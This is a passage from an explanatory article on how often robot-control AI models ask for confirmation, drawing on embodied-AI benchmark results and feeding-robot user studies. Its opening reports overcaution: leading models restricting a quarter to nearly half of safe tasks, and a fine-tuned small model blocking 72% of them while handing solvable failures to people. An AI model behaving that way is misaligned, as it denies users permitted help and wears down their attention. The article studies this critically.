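| MiMo-Embodied (7B) | 0% | 17% | 35% |

The leading general-purpose models nearly always asked when they should have, but they also interfered with a quarter to two-fifths of the safe tasks. They were even more cautious on single images, where Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 49% of the safe tasks. The last two models in the table, which are small and designed for robots, hardly ever asked. One of them, MiMo-Embodied, restricted a third of the safe tasks but never asked for missing information.

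A model can correctly decide to ask and still ask a poor question. Claude Opus 5.5 chose to ask in 89% of the cases that called for a question, but identified what was missing and asked about it usefully in only about 78%.

Cui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. Its overall score on the sequences rose from 13% to 27%, and it stopped trying to recover alone from failures that needed a person. But the share of recoverable failures that it handed to a person rose from 7% to 56%, and it restricted 72% of safe tasks. A robot with this model would keep calling its owner about problems it could have solved, and the owner would soon have good reason to dismiss the calls.

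The scenes in this test came from a video generator because many of the hazards would be dangerous to stage. Neither test involved a finished household or humanoid robot. A manufacturer can limit such a robot's force and speed, or require confirmation for a fixed list of actions, whatever the model decides. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) takes a step towards realistic use, with 65 simulated household tasks in which the instructions are deliberately ambiguous and the robot can question a simulated user before acting. Because a simulated user never tires of questions, such a test can show whether a robot asks, but not whether a person would keep paying attention to its questions.

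### What people want from a feeding robot

Some of the best evidence of how users feel about confirming physical actions comes from robots that feed people who have limited movement. Every bite involves several decisions, and the robot brings a fork close to the user's face.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) invited ten people with mobility impairments to try a robot arm that fed them pieces of fruit. In the least autonomous version, the user chose how the fork picked up the fruit, and how and when it approached the mouth. Other versions automated one of these three decisions, sometimes with a deliberate mistake that the robot then corrected. Another eight people judged videos of the robot online.

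Neither group showed a statistically significant preference for any level of autonomy. The low-autonomy version took more effort than full autonomy, which the ten had tried in an earlier session, but automating a single decision didn't noticeably reduce the effort. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and their comments suggest they wanted different things. One man, paralysed from the neck down, disliked going "step by step" and wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another preferred autonomy for most things but wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed after an error, such as failing to pick up the food. His suggestion is close to what KnowNo's successors are designed to do.

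People with more severe impairments rated the robot higher for control, effort and willingness to use it. They did so regardless of which version they had tried, so the ratings do not show that they wanted more autonomy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who can do more for themselves expect more of a robot.

On average, the participants also said they would accept errors in picking up food about 30% of the time and errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. These rates are much higher than anyone would accept for a car changing lanes, but they make sense for dropped fruit because a prompt before every attempt would burden the user more than an occasional second try.

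How the robot asks also matters. Participants preferred to control it by voice when they ate alone, but gave higher ratings to a screen when they ate with others. One said voice control interrupted the conversation.

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested a later version outside the laboratory. By default, the robot waits for the user before each stage of a bite, but the user can let it continue automatically after picking up the food, before approaching the mouth and before moving away. Five people with motor impairments and one of the paper's authors, who is paralysed from the neck down, each ate a meal with it on a university campus.

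A typical bite with the robot took between one and almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Much of the difference between users arose because those who gave commands by voice or with a joystick held in the mouth had to stop chewing or talking before they could answer a prompt, while those who could touch a screen didn't.

The author then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. In some lighting, the camera was so unreliable at finding his face that he didn't want the arm to approach by itself and risk "nearing my eyes". He steered it to his mouth himself, which at first took many separate commands. Then he worked out a resting position from which a single button press would bring the fork straight to his mouth, which removed most of the effort while still letting him decide when the fork approached.

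Asking whether to bring the next bite is useful even if the robot never makes a mistake, because the user may be coughing or in the middle of a sentence. The protection against injury comes mainly from a force limit and an emergency stop button the user can press. Near the face, the arm stops if the force on the fork exceeds one newton, about the weight of a small apple. Because the prompts don't have to prevent every injury, the designers can let users turn some of them off.

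The robot still needed a lot of attention. The author could eat while watching television, but he gave up eating while working because he had to keep watching the arm. But he found it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even though it took three times as long.

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants compared robots with four levels of autonomy across household tasks. They preferred robots that prioritized user control significantly more strongly when the task was high-risk, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. But they also felt a strong sense of agency when a robot acted by itself, if they had programmed it themselves. A parent might therefore accept a robot that makes snacks without asking, as long as the parent has chosen the ingredients it may use. The robot would then need to ask only when a recipe called for any other ingredient.
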